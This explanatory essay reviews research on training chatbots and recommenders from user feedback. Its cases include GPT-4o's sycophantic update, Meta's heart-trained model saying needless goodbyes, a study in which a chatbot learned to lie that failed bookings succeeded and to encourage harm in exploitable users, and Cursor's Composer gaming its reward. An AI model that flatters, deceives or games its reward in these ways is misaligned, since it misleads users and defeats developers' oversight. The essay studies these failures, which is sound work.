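According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates the model by fine-tuning a pre-trained model on examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Among other things, these signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

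The update reached all users on 25 April. It made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to please people at the expense of honesty or good advice. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

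OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the thumbs reward, better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one. Either of two changes alone would leave the candid answer ahead: a thumbs reward that favours the flattering answer by 0.12 would cut the lead to 0.08, and a memory change that favours it by 0.10 would cut the lead to 0.10. With both changes, the flattering answer would score 0.02 higher, and a team that tested each change separately would have missed this.

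OpenAI did not report how a version without the thumbs reward would have behaved, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that reward. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter OpenAI statement, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a better target but, as the feeds showed, it is much harder to measure.

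Before the release, offline tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about behaviour block future launches. The A/B test was also not fully independent of the training, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, which were also part of the reward.

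This was a batch update rather than continual learning. OpenAI trained a model, tested it and released it, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the weights changed while people used it. The case still bears on whether deployed agents should keep learning, because a continual learner could take its reward from the same buttons. A chatbot updated every five hours, as in Cursor's loop, would go through nine updates in the two days OpenAI spent monitoring the release. If the reward favoured flattery, each update could make the model slightly more flattering, perhaps by too little for a tester to object. Faster learning might also have helped, if enough annoyed users had pressed thumbs-down. OpenAI did use user feedback, along with other signals, to recognise the problem after the release.

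### Hearts at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed experiment, in which Meta turned "Love Reactions" from users of its Meta AI chatbot into a reward. Users give this reaction by holding a finger on a message and choosing a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand.

They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The figure for thumbs-ups was 5%. These are correlations, and people who enjoy talking to a chatbot may well give more hearts and come back more often, whatever it writes.

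Users give hearts too rarely for the team to score every answer by them, so the team trained a second model, P[Love], to estimate the chance that a user would give an answer a heart. The team trained it on a million answers, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. Only 0.1% of answers in production had a heart, but the team raised the share to 10% in the training data so that the model had enough examples of hearted answers to learn from.

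P[Love] predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta saw in live tests. But none of those versions had been directly optimised for hearts, so the result could not show how well the score would predict hearts once a model was trained to raise it. P[Love] was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

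Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on P[Love]. All three had weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on P[Love] | Hearts per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
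| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The gains of 9.7% and 28% are therefore about 97 and 280 extra hearts per million answers. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts. Han and colleagues calculated this interval as if every prompt were independent. But one enthusiastic user can give many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The larger gain is much harder to attribute to chance.

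The goodbyes were reward hacking. People often give a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, and it kept doing so when a user typed gibberish several times in a row. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

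Yet the goodbyes can explain only a small part of the gain in hearts. The share of answers with "bye" rose by about 2.1 percentage points, or 21,000 answers per million. If each of those answers was twice as likely as usual to get a heart, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest presumably came from the model's tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

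It is much harder to say whether the cheerfulness was a hack. Users may have preferred it, and a friendlier chatbot is no worse if its advice stays the same. But training for warmth may also change the advice. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained for warmth made more errors, and that the increase was larger when users included their own beliefs in their messages.

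P[Love] did not change during this training, so it kept rewarding a fourth goodbye as if it were the first. Fresh reactions from users would probably have corrected that habit, but they would not have corrected the cheerful tone, because real users did give the cheerful versions more hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness. This would rule out pointless goodbyes, but it still depends on the helpfulness score being right.

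### Simulated users who can be manipulated

The GPT-4o update and Meta's experiment both changed how a model treated its users on average. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could learn to treat some users much worse than others. The study used simulated users because such an experiment could harm real people.

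The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated chatbot, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. This is a simple way to learn from on-policy data.

There were four kinds of conversation, and at first every simulated user gave feedback that a chatbot could exploit:

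- Users in a therapy-like chat wanted support for a harmful habit. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed, and they could not see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
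- Users asked political questions that revealed their views. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the views were.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic. Only some users now rewarded harmful encouragement, and each user's background information contained hints about whether they would. Even when just 2% of users rewarded it, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

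As a simplified example, suppose 98% of users like good advice and 2% like harmful advice, and each user rates the kind they like 1 and the other kind −1. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice gets an average rating of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while one that gives everyone harmful advice gets −0.96. A chatbot that tells the two groups apart and gives each the advice it likes gets 1. An A/B test would show this as a small rise in satisfaction, and a random sample of a hundred conversations would contain about two bad ones on average.

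The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have been falsely reassured. Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, another language model, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from travelling instead, which the filter was worse at recognising.

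Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original because the test questions did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

The simulation shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in real products. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some users exploitable, and they concede that the smoking scenario in particular is unrealistic. They do not estimate the share of exploitable people in any real service, but even 2% of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported for ChatGPT at the time of the rollback would be 10 million people. The booking result does not depend on a gullible minority, because any customer who cannot see the error may thank the chatbot for a booking that does not exist.

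### Learning from the next message

A thumbs-down shows the developer only that something was wrong, but the user's next message often shows what it was. A request for a shorter answer, for example, comes close to instructive feedback.

Such messages are also far more common than hearts. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Users tried again with some feedback on the previous answer in about 26.5% of their messages, and gave praise in 1.25%. These shares are approximate because feedback is hard to tell apart from ordinary conversation. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that a language model's labels of positive feedback, negative feedback or none matched their own only 55% of the time.

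Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had a model rewrite the criticised answer using the user's message, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. On conversations held back for testing, a language-model judge chose the trained model's answers over ChatGPT's in 52.0% of comparisons, up from 32.5% before training. However, a version that rewrote its answers without the feedback reached 46.3%, so the feedback accounts for about 6 of the nearly 20 percentage points gained.

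Most of the benefit also depended on a reward model that filtered out poor rewrites and low-quality data. Without it, the gain was only 2.5 points. The filter helps keep out harmful requests and contradictory feedback, but it also means that users' messages alone did not determine what the model learned.

Liu and colleagues, a separate team from New York University, found another problem with praise. Users sometimes praised a chatbot for going along with an inappropriate request, or to encourage it to continue with one. The team therefore used only negative feedback. Training on answers that used the content of the complaint helped on short test questions written by people, but not on longer, more complex ones. This may be partly because a complaint about an old model is of limited use to a better one. On one set of conversations, a stronger model's answer using the complaint beat the answer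 it gave without the complaint only 48% of the time, even when the scorer took the complaint into account.

A method without a separate reward model comes from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. It uses the model's own reaction to the next message. For each word, or part of a word, the method calculates

A = log [π(y | x, o) / π(y | x)],

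where y is the word the model wrote, x is everything before it, and o is the user's next message. The top of the fraction is the probability the model gives that word when it can already see the next message. If A is negative, the word looks worse in hindsight, and training makes it less likely.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model answers in a full sentence, and the user complains. Once the complaint is in its context, the model gives the extra words a lower probability. If the probability of one of those words falls from 60% to 6%, A is about −2.3 for that word. If the user changes the subject instead of complaining, A stays close to zero and the model learns almost nothing, which is usually right.

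Training on real conversations produced modest gains. An 8-billion-parameter model's score on a test of following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0% after training on 14,000 WildChat conversations that another team had selected for useful feedback. With randomly chosen conversations it rose to 84.5%, and results on hard maths and coding questions got slightly worse. Both sets were old logs of other models' answers, but in a separate test with simulated users, the model learned continually. When a user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, it soon reversed what it had learned. That would help someone whose tastes change, but Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot distinguish a reasonable preference from an attempt to make the model misbehave.

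### Polite thanks for a failure

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested something closer to continual learning from approval. A very small language model shopped for simulated users in an online store, with 30 new tasks a day. A second model read each user's reaction and decided whether the attempt had succeeded. Every night, the shopping model trained on the attempts judged successful.

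The model initially scored 13 out of 100 on a fixed set of test tasks. After two weeks of training on attempts that had actually succeeded, it scored about 62. Results were far less reliable with a version of the second model that read users' reactions. In two of five runs the score reached 55 and 57, but in the other three it fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

In one of those three runs, a shopper asked for loafers and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the second model gave that reaction the maximum score. One to three such mistakes in a run were enough to make the shopping model learn to stop buying. It ended up scoring lower than a model that had never learned, which scored about 14.

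Kongsilp then had the second model first check whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. After two weeks, four of five runs now scored between 53 and 60. But few reactions gave a clear verdict to learn from, and by day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22. The tasks had not become harder, so a copy frozen on day 14 would have done much better than the model that kept learning.

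In another test, which simulated customer service, the customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked. The second model interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it passed on as lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Interpreting the messages better could not fix this, because the customers did not know the agent had failed. These were tiny models and simulated users, so the collapses may not carry over to a large chatbot that learns from millions of people at once, although more data would not remove an error that most customers share.

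### Should developers use thumbs-up data at all?

After the GPT-4o rollback, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that using any thumbs-up data in training is risky because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI says that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers but is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's example is about thumbs-down ratings and Lowe's worry is about thumbs-up ratings, so a developer could accept both positions by training only on thumbs-down ratings. That would remove the direct reward for flattery, but it would still penalize unwelcome truths. In the booking simulation, the chatbot learned to lie partly because users reacted badly when it admitted the error.

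There is also evidence that approval is not the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked sycophancy through every saved stage of several fully open models. It attributes most of it to pre-training and to fine-tuning on example answers, which both come before any training on people's preferences. If that holds for commercial chatbots, removing the thumbs reward would still leave a fairly sycophantic model. But standard preference training uses annotators who compare answers, and they have less reason than users to enjoy being told they are right. The finding is also consistent with a reward from users making an existing tendency worse, which OpenAI thinks probably happened in April 2025.

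A developer can also collect thumbs-downs without training on them, and have people read the conversations to find out what went wrong. A thumbs-down for a false booking counts the same as one for an honest refusal, but a reader can usually tell them apart. Reading conversations is slower and misses failures that users never notice, but it does not teach the model to avoid complaints.

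## Why can optimising a live proxy make things worse?

OpenAI's A/B test suggested that users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, yet the company withdrew it within days. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study this kind of failure mathematically. They compare a proxy reward with a true reward, which captures what people actually want. The two are hackable if some change of policy would raise the average proxy reward and lower the average true reward. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ for which

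J₁(π′) > J₁(π) and J₂(π′) < J₂(π),

where J₁(π) is the total proxy reward that policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) is its total true reward. If there are no such policies, an agent can never lower the true reward by raising the proxy, however long it trains.

### Few proxies are completely safe

Their simplest example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is safe, because no set of rooms with a higher proxy reward is worth less to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the robot earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. In this example, leaving rooms out of the reward is harmless only if their combined value is no greater than that of any single room left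 in, and a reward based on clicks or acceptances leaves out a great deal.

The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, so it has only eight policies. Most learning agents choose actions with certain probabilities and can adjust those probabilities by any small amount. For such agents, Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy is safe only if it puts all the policies in exactly the same order as the true reward. (The one exception is the useless case where one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.)

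To be safe to optimise, a proxy has to match the relative sizes of the differences in benefit between outcomes, as well as their order. Suppose a chatbot can give a poor, good or excellent answer, with approval rates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and benefits to the user of 0, 0.8 and 1. Approval puts the three answers in the right order. But a chatbot that gives the excellent answer 65% of the time and the poor answer 35% of the time has higher approval than one that always gives the good answer (0.63 against 0.6), even though its benefit is lower (0.65 against 0.8).

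The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It makes no assumption about how the environment responds to the agent. The result still holds if we consider only policies that come close to the highest proxy reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because the agent can still vary its action probabilities slightly within either group.

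The result does not cover a finite list of policies, such as five finished checkpoints from which a company picks one. For such a list, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always a safe proxy that differs from the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this theorem by requiring the policies to differ in more than one direction. With two policies of unequal quality, for example, a proxy that distinguishes them must rank them either correctly or backwards. The theorem gives some support to GitHub's practice of using live acceptance only to choose between finished models, but the company can't tell from the theorem whether acceptance is a safe proxy.

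Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. Two rewards count as hackable even if no realistic training run would reach the policies that they rank differently. In the example above, further training would lead to a chatbot that always gives the excellent answer, which is best on both measures. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety, but it doesn't imply that harm will follow. For evidence of how often it does, Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

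### A chatbot that improves before it gets worse

An invented example shows how the same training can help at first and do harm later. A chatbot gives three kinds of answer:

| Answer | Starting share | Approval | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Helpful | 9% | 0.6 | 1 |
| Flattering | 1% | 0.7 | −0.5 |

Training multiplies each share by exp(b × approval), then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The number b measures how hard the training pushes towards approval. Developers often train language models to maximise a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and this formula is the exact solution to that problem. A larger b corresponds to a weaker penalty.

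| b | Helpful answers | Flattering answers | Average approval | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1% | 0.511 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 20% | 6% | 0.532 | 0.170 |
| 20 | 32% | 26% | 0.583 | 0.186 |
| 30 | 27% | 60% | 0.646 | −0.031 |
| 40 | 14% | 84% | 0.681 | −0.280 |

Approval rises throughout, while benefit rises and then falls. Helpful answers account for most of the early improvement because they start out nine times as common as flattering ones. Flattering answers have higher approval, so their share grows faster and overtakes that of helpful answers at about b = 22.

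Benefit peaks near b = 16, at about 0.20. A team that checked only at 0, 10 and 20 would see benefit rising each time and conclude that the training was working, although benefit would already be falling by b = 20. Early success is therefore poor evidence that the next step is safe. In the starting mix, approval and benefit have a correlation of about 0.70, which would seem to justify trusting the proxy. But by b = 40 it is about −0.8, because most of the remaining variation is between flattering answers and helpful ones.

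The steps also add up, so forty updates with b = 1 have the same effect as one with b = 40, as long as the approval rates stay the same. A developer who trains a model once can choose where to stop, but an agent that never stops learning keeps moving down the table unless something holds it near the starting mix. A penalty for moving away from the latest version, rather than from the original one, would not do that. A release test that checked only whether each version had higher approval than the last would pass all forty updates.

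Real training runs can fail more abruptly than this. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which both rewards rose for a while, and then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition of reward hacking. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under a base policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In one example, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic in a simulator, and the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than typical human driving. If the starting mix is the base policy, the invented chatbot is reward hacking at b = 30 and b = 40 but not at b = 20.

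This weaker standard is easier to meet. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, an agent that optimises a proxy repaired with feedback does no worse than the base policy. That guarantee would be useful to a company whose alternative is to keep the base policy, but it would still allow the chatbot's benefit to fall from its peak of 0.20 back to 0.085.

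### Loopholes, missed goals and changed users

Sometimes the measurement has a loophole, as when Composer avoided a penalty by producing broken tool calls. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was meant to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, causing the model that scored it to misjudge the result. Once people notice such behaviour, they usually agree that it is an error, and engineers can often fix it by changing how they record or calculate the reward.

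An accurate measurement can also be of the wrong thing. Nothing in the Twitter audit suggests that Twitter miscounted its users' clicks and replies, but its algorithm picked political tweets that those users said they liked less. Likewise, the approval rates in the invented example are correct, so collecting more approval data would only confirm that people approve of flattery. To fix this, the company has to measure something else.

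The agent can also change the people who supply the signal. Someone who sees a lot of outrage may come to want more of it, and their clicks would then accurately reflect what they want. This is harder to deal with than a loophole or a missed goal, because it is no longer clear whether the company should judge the feed by the person's old preferences or their new ones.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

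*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. The bank's records then seem to confirm the prediction.

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction, which also applies to a feed. Suppose certain users click on 60% of the political videos they see when the feed predicts 50%. Each percentage point added to the prediction makes the feed show them more politics, which raises their actual click rate by a quarter of a point. If the feed is retrained to predict 60%, the click rate rises to 62.5%. Retraining again raises the prediction to 62.5% and the click rate to about 63.1%. With further retraining, the prediction and the click rate both settle at about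 63.3%. They call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back.

Change that an agent causes in its own environment can die away, which complicates the case for never-ending learning. Behdin and colleagues list this kind of change among their reasons to keep adapting, and refer to performative prediction in a footnote. In the example, the feed can stop learning once it reaches 63.3% if nothing else changes.

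Retraining does not always settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if

ε < γ/β,

where ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the training loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. In other words, the data must not react too strongly to the model. When they do, predictions can swing back and forth. A navigation app that predicts a jam may send so many drivers elsewhere that the road stays clear, and then predict a clear road and cause a jam.

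Perdomo and colleagues also ran a simulation with 18,357 real loan records. Simulated applicants adjusted three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky without becoming more likely to repay. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the adjustments were small, but failed to settle when they were large.

A stable model may also not be the best one, even on its own measure. In the feed example, the stable model has an average squared error of 0.232. If the feed predicted 70% instead, these users would click only 65% of the time, but its average squared error would be slightly lower, at 0.230. Exaggerating the prediction makes the users more predictable, which lowers the error by more than the exaggeration raises it. Ordinary retraining would not find this model because it treats the users' behaviour as fixed, but an agent that learned from the long-run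 results of its predictions could find it.

Checking predictions against outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a model's predictions can match the outcomes it helps cause even when its average loss is as high as possible.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows that retraining can converge even if the model has a large influence on outcomes. The outcomes must also depend on some factor that the model does not affect, and the developer must suitably normalise or regularise the model, which broadly means limiting the size of its weights. In this setting, two successive updates are enough to work out how strong the feedback is. In the feed example, raising the prediction by 10 points raised the click rate by 2.5 points, so the strength is 0.25. The company could use this to calculate the end point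 of 63.3% without retraining again.

These results are about prediction, and they don't show that the factor retraining finds is a good one to optimise. For a chatbot trained on approval, that factor might be users' lasting fondness for flattery.

### An incentive to change the users

A recommender can score better by changing its users, even if nobody designed it to plan ahead. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a system judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can improve by learning its users' tastes, or by making its users easier to predict, for example by driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict.

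Krueger and colleagues tested whether making the algorithm count only the immediate reward prevents this. They used a small game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its past self. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward compared with cooperating, but takes 1 off the next reward. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. An agent that counts only the current reward should defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to improve its future conditions. In a feed, that could mean making users more likely to click later.

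Agents with a standard learning algorithm defected, as intended. Many agents cooperated when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several copies of an agent and repeatedly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Copies that cooperate tend to end up in better conditions, so they are more likely to survive the selection. Q-learning sometimes failed even without this selection, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, although it too counted only the current reward.

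A company that runs several versions of a feed and keeps the one with the most engagement is doing something similar to population-based training. Each version may optimise only for the next click, but the selection favours versions that make users more inclined to click. Li and colleagues' algorithm for Yahoo treated each visit as a separate problem, but a company comparing versions of such an algorithm could still select for this effect.

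Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which seeing a topic always increased a reader's interest in it, and readers came back more or less often depending on how much the top story interested them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. Among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, those with population-based training caused more drift at the same level of accuracy. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how much real readers change. But it shows that changing the training method can increase the drift even when the reward stays the same.

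Rotating the learners between copies of the environment was meant to remove the incentive, because a learner would not benefit from changes it had made itself. This largely worked in the small tests but not in the simulated news service.

### Tastes that are easier to satisfy

An agent that aims for long-term engagement has a more direct incentive to change people. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others because there is more content for them, and a strong taste for one thing can produce more engagement than a mild interest in many. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers u and an item as a list x. The value of the item to the user is u·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. The recommender can increase this value by choosing a better item x or by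 changing the user's preferences u.

In one simulation, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards a single point. A myopic recommender, which optimised only for the user's next choice, did the same to a lesser degree. When items appeared at random, preferences stayed more varied and drifted the other way.

Carroll and colleagues use the random recommender to approximate how people's preferences would change without any recommender. They ask how much users would have valued the same items if their preferences had changed in that way. For example, a user may value crime videos at 0.9 each after watching them for months, but would have valued them at 0.3 after months of random videos. The gap of 0.6 counts against the recommender. On the resulting metric, the reinforcement learning policy did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than a policy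 trained with a penalty for shifting preferences.

The penalty can also discourage changes that people would welcome, such as discovering jazz through a good recommendation. Carroll and colleagues accept this and treat a large gap as a reason to investigate further. Their experiment, like the simulated news service, uses invented users whose preferences respond to what they see. The researchers note that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence real recommenders have.

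Still, they identify a weakness in engagement metrics that does not depend on the simulation. If a recommender completely replaced someone's tastes and the person stayed engaged, the metrics would record a success. Fresh data would not reveal the problem either, because it would come from the person with the new tastes, so an agent that kept learning would just adapt to a change it had caused.

### Do live users catch reward hacking?

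Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from live use, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores reactions. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with, because real users have work to finish and are less likely than a simulator to reward cheating.

The argument is good for errors that users notice and punish. Suppose the invented chatbot has reached b = 40, and users then tire of flattery, so approval for flattery falls from 0.7 to 0.55. A frozen model would keep flattering people, with an average benefit of −0.28. After another forty updates with b = 1, a model that kept learning would give helpful answers 55% of the time, with an average benefit of 0.32.

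Cursor's two cases support the argument less well. Composer was already working for real users when it learned to make broken tool calls and ask needless questions. Training would have continued in the wrong direction if the engineers had not corrected the reward.

If users like a harmful behaviour, training on fresh ratings will make it more common. As long as the approval of flattery stays at 0.7, every new batch of ratings trains the invented chatbot to flatter more.

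Users may also notice a harm only after they have given their feedback. For example, a coding shortcut might save a programmer an hour today but, one time in ten, cause a fault three months later that takes twenty hours to fix. Each use would then save one hour and lead to an average of two hours of repairs. The programmer's feedback on the day would still be positive every time, and a model updated every five hours would go through more than 400 updates before the first fault appeared.

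Other harms fall on people who give no feedback. Gilbert and colleagues mention Los Gatos, a town in California where routing algorithms contributed to congestion by directing drivers along a suburban short cut that could not handle the traffic. A driver who saved a few minutes might well rate the route highly, while residents who never opened the app had no way to rate it. Updating the model more often would add data from drivers but would still leave out those residents.

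## When is the signal good enough to learn from?

Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to a reward that can be trusted, so each team has to find out whether its own reward qualifies, and much of this can be tested. The reward has to arrive soon enough to be useful, and for enough of the agent's actions. It can't be so noisy that it hides real differences. The team also has to know which action earned the reward, and the actions that raise it have to improve the outcome people care about.

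A reward can satisfy some of these conditions well and others poorly. For example, a thumbs-up arrives within seconds, but only from the few users who press the button.

### Outcomes that arrive too late

Gazi and colleagues give the example of a health app that aims to improve someone's heart health over six months. An agent that waited for that result before learning would be no help to that person. It needs a surrogate, the statistical term for an early measure that can stand in for a late outcome.

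Among the methods that Gazi and colleagues list is one that Athey and colleagues proposed in 2019, the surrogate index. It starts from older records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome, and uses them to build a prediction,

index = E[Y | S, X],

where Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measures and X is what the team knew about each person beforehand. In a new experiment, the team compares the average index in the two groups instead of waiting for Y.

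Suppose a company wants people to stay subscribed to its language-learning app for a year. In its old records, 50% of those who took at least three lessons in their first week stayed that long, as did 20% of everyone else. A new policy for sending reminders raises the share who take at least three lessons in that week from 40% to 50%. The average index rises from 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32% to 35%, so after one week the company can predict a gain of three percentage points in the share who stay for a year.

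The prediction is valid only if the late outcome does not depend on the action among people with the same background and early measures (Y is independent of the action given S and X). The reminders could easily break this condition. People who take three lessons unprompted are probably keen, while those who do so because of a reminder may be no keener than before. If the prompted people still stay at the old rate of 20%, the true figure remains 32% and the reminders have not improved retention. If the reminders also annoy people enough to make them cancel, the true figure falls while the index still shows a gain.

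Adding more early measures can improve the index. For example, if the app also recorded how many people turned off notifications, the index could account for some of the annoyance. The older records must also be representative of current users, so an index built on records from before a price rise may predict badly after it.

### Evidence from past experiments

A team can't check these assumptions with early data alone, but it may have old A/B tests whose late outcomes are now known. For each test, it can compare the change in the proxy with the change in the outcome. The figures below are invented.

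| What the app changed | Lessons in the first week | Subscribers after a year |
|---|---|---|
| More reminders | +10% | −1% |
| Shorter lessons | +8% | 0% |
| Clearer explanations | +3% | +2% |
| Faster loading | +2% | +1% |

People who take more lessons are more likely to keep their subscriptions, but the changes that raised lessons the most did the least for subscriptions. An agent rewarded for lessons would learn to send reminders. Because an agent chooses actions, its reward needs to track how those actions affect subscriptions, which cannot be inferred from a correlation between people.

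Meta linked hearts to retention only by comparing users with one another. Its live tests of different chatbot versions checked predicted hearts against actual hearts, so they didn't show that a version that received more hearts would keep more users.

Across many small tests, chance differences between groups can make the proxy look better than it is. If one group happens to contain keener people, it will show both more lessons and more subscriptions even when the change had no effect. A team can avoid this problem by randomly splitting the people in each test in half, then measuring the change in the proxy in one half and the change in the outcome in the other.

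The old tests should also resemble what the agent will do. The team can learn little about reminders from tests of loading speed. Even a proxy that passes may fail once an agent has pushed it well beyond the range of those tests.

### Rewards that exist but go unseen

Sometimes an action has a good or bad result that nobody records. In 2024, Parisi and colleagues introduced the Monitored Markov decision process to model this situation. A monitor between the agent and the environment determines whether the agent sees the reward. The agent still aims to maximise the true reward, including the part it can't see.

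*Beyond Optimism* (2024) emphasises that an unseen reward is different from a reward of zero. Even when most actions earn zero, each zero the agent sees gives it information. A chatbot user who presses neither thumbs-up nor thumbs-down has given no rating, and a developer who records this as zero has made up a reward.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested what happens if an agent treats the two as the same. A simulated robot moves around a ten-by-ten grid with eight plants. It receives a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one, and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The robot can ask for monitoring, which shows it the reward for that step but carries a further penalty of 0.2. The best policy is to learn how to water the plants and then stop asking for monitoring.

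They compared three ways of handling the missing rewards:

- One agent replaced each missing reward with zero. Watering a dry plant then appeared to earn 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it, and the agent learned to ask for monitoring all the time.
- Another agent threw away every step with a missing reward. It kept asking for monitoring whenever it watered.
- The third used the rewards it had seen to train a reward model, which estimated the rest. It soon stopped asking and performed best.

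A product that interrupts people with surveys has a similar choice. But the robot could safely stop asking only because the reward rule never changed. If users' preferences change, an agent that has stopped asking may go on using an outdated reward model, so it makes sense to keep running a few surveys.

### The risk of filling the gaps

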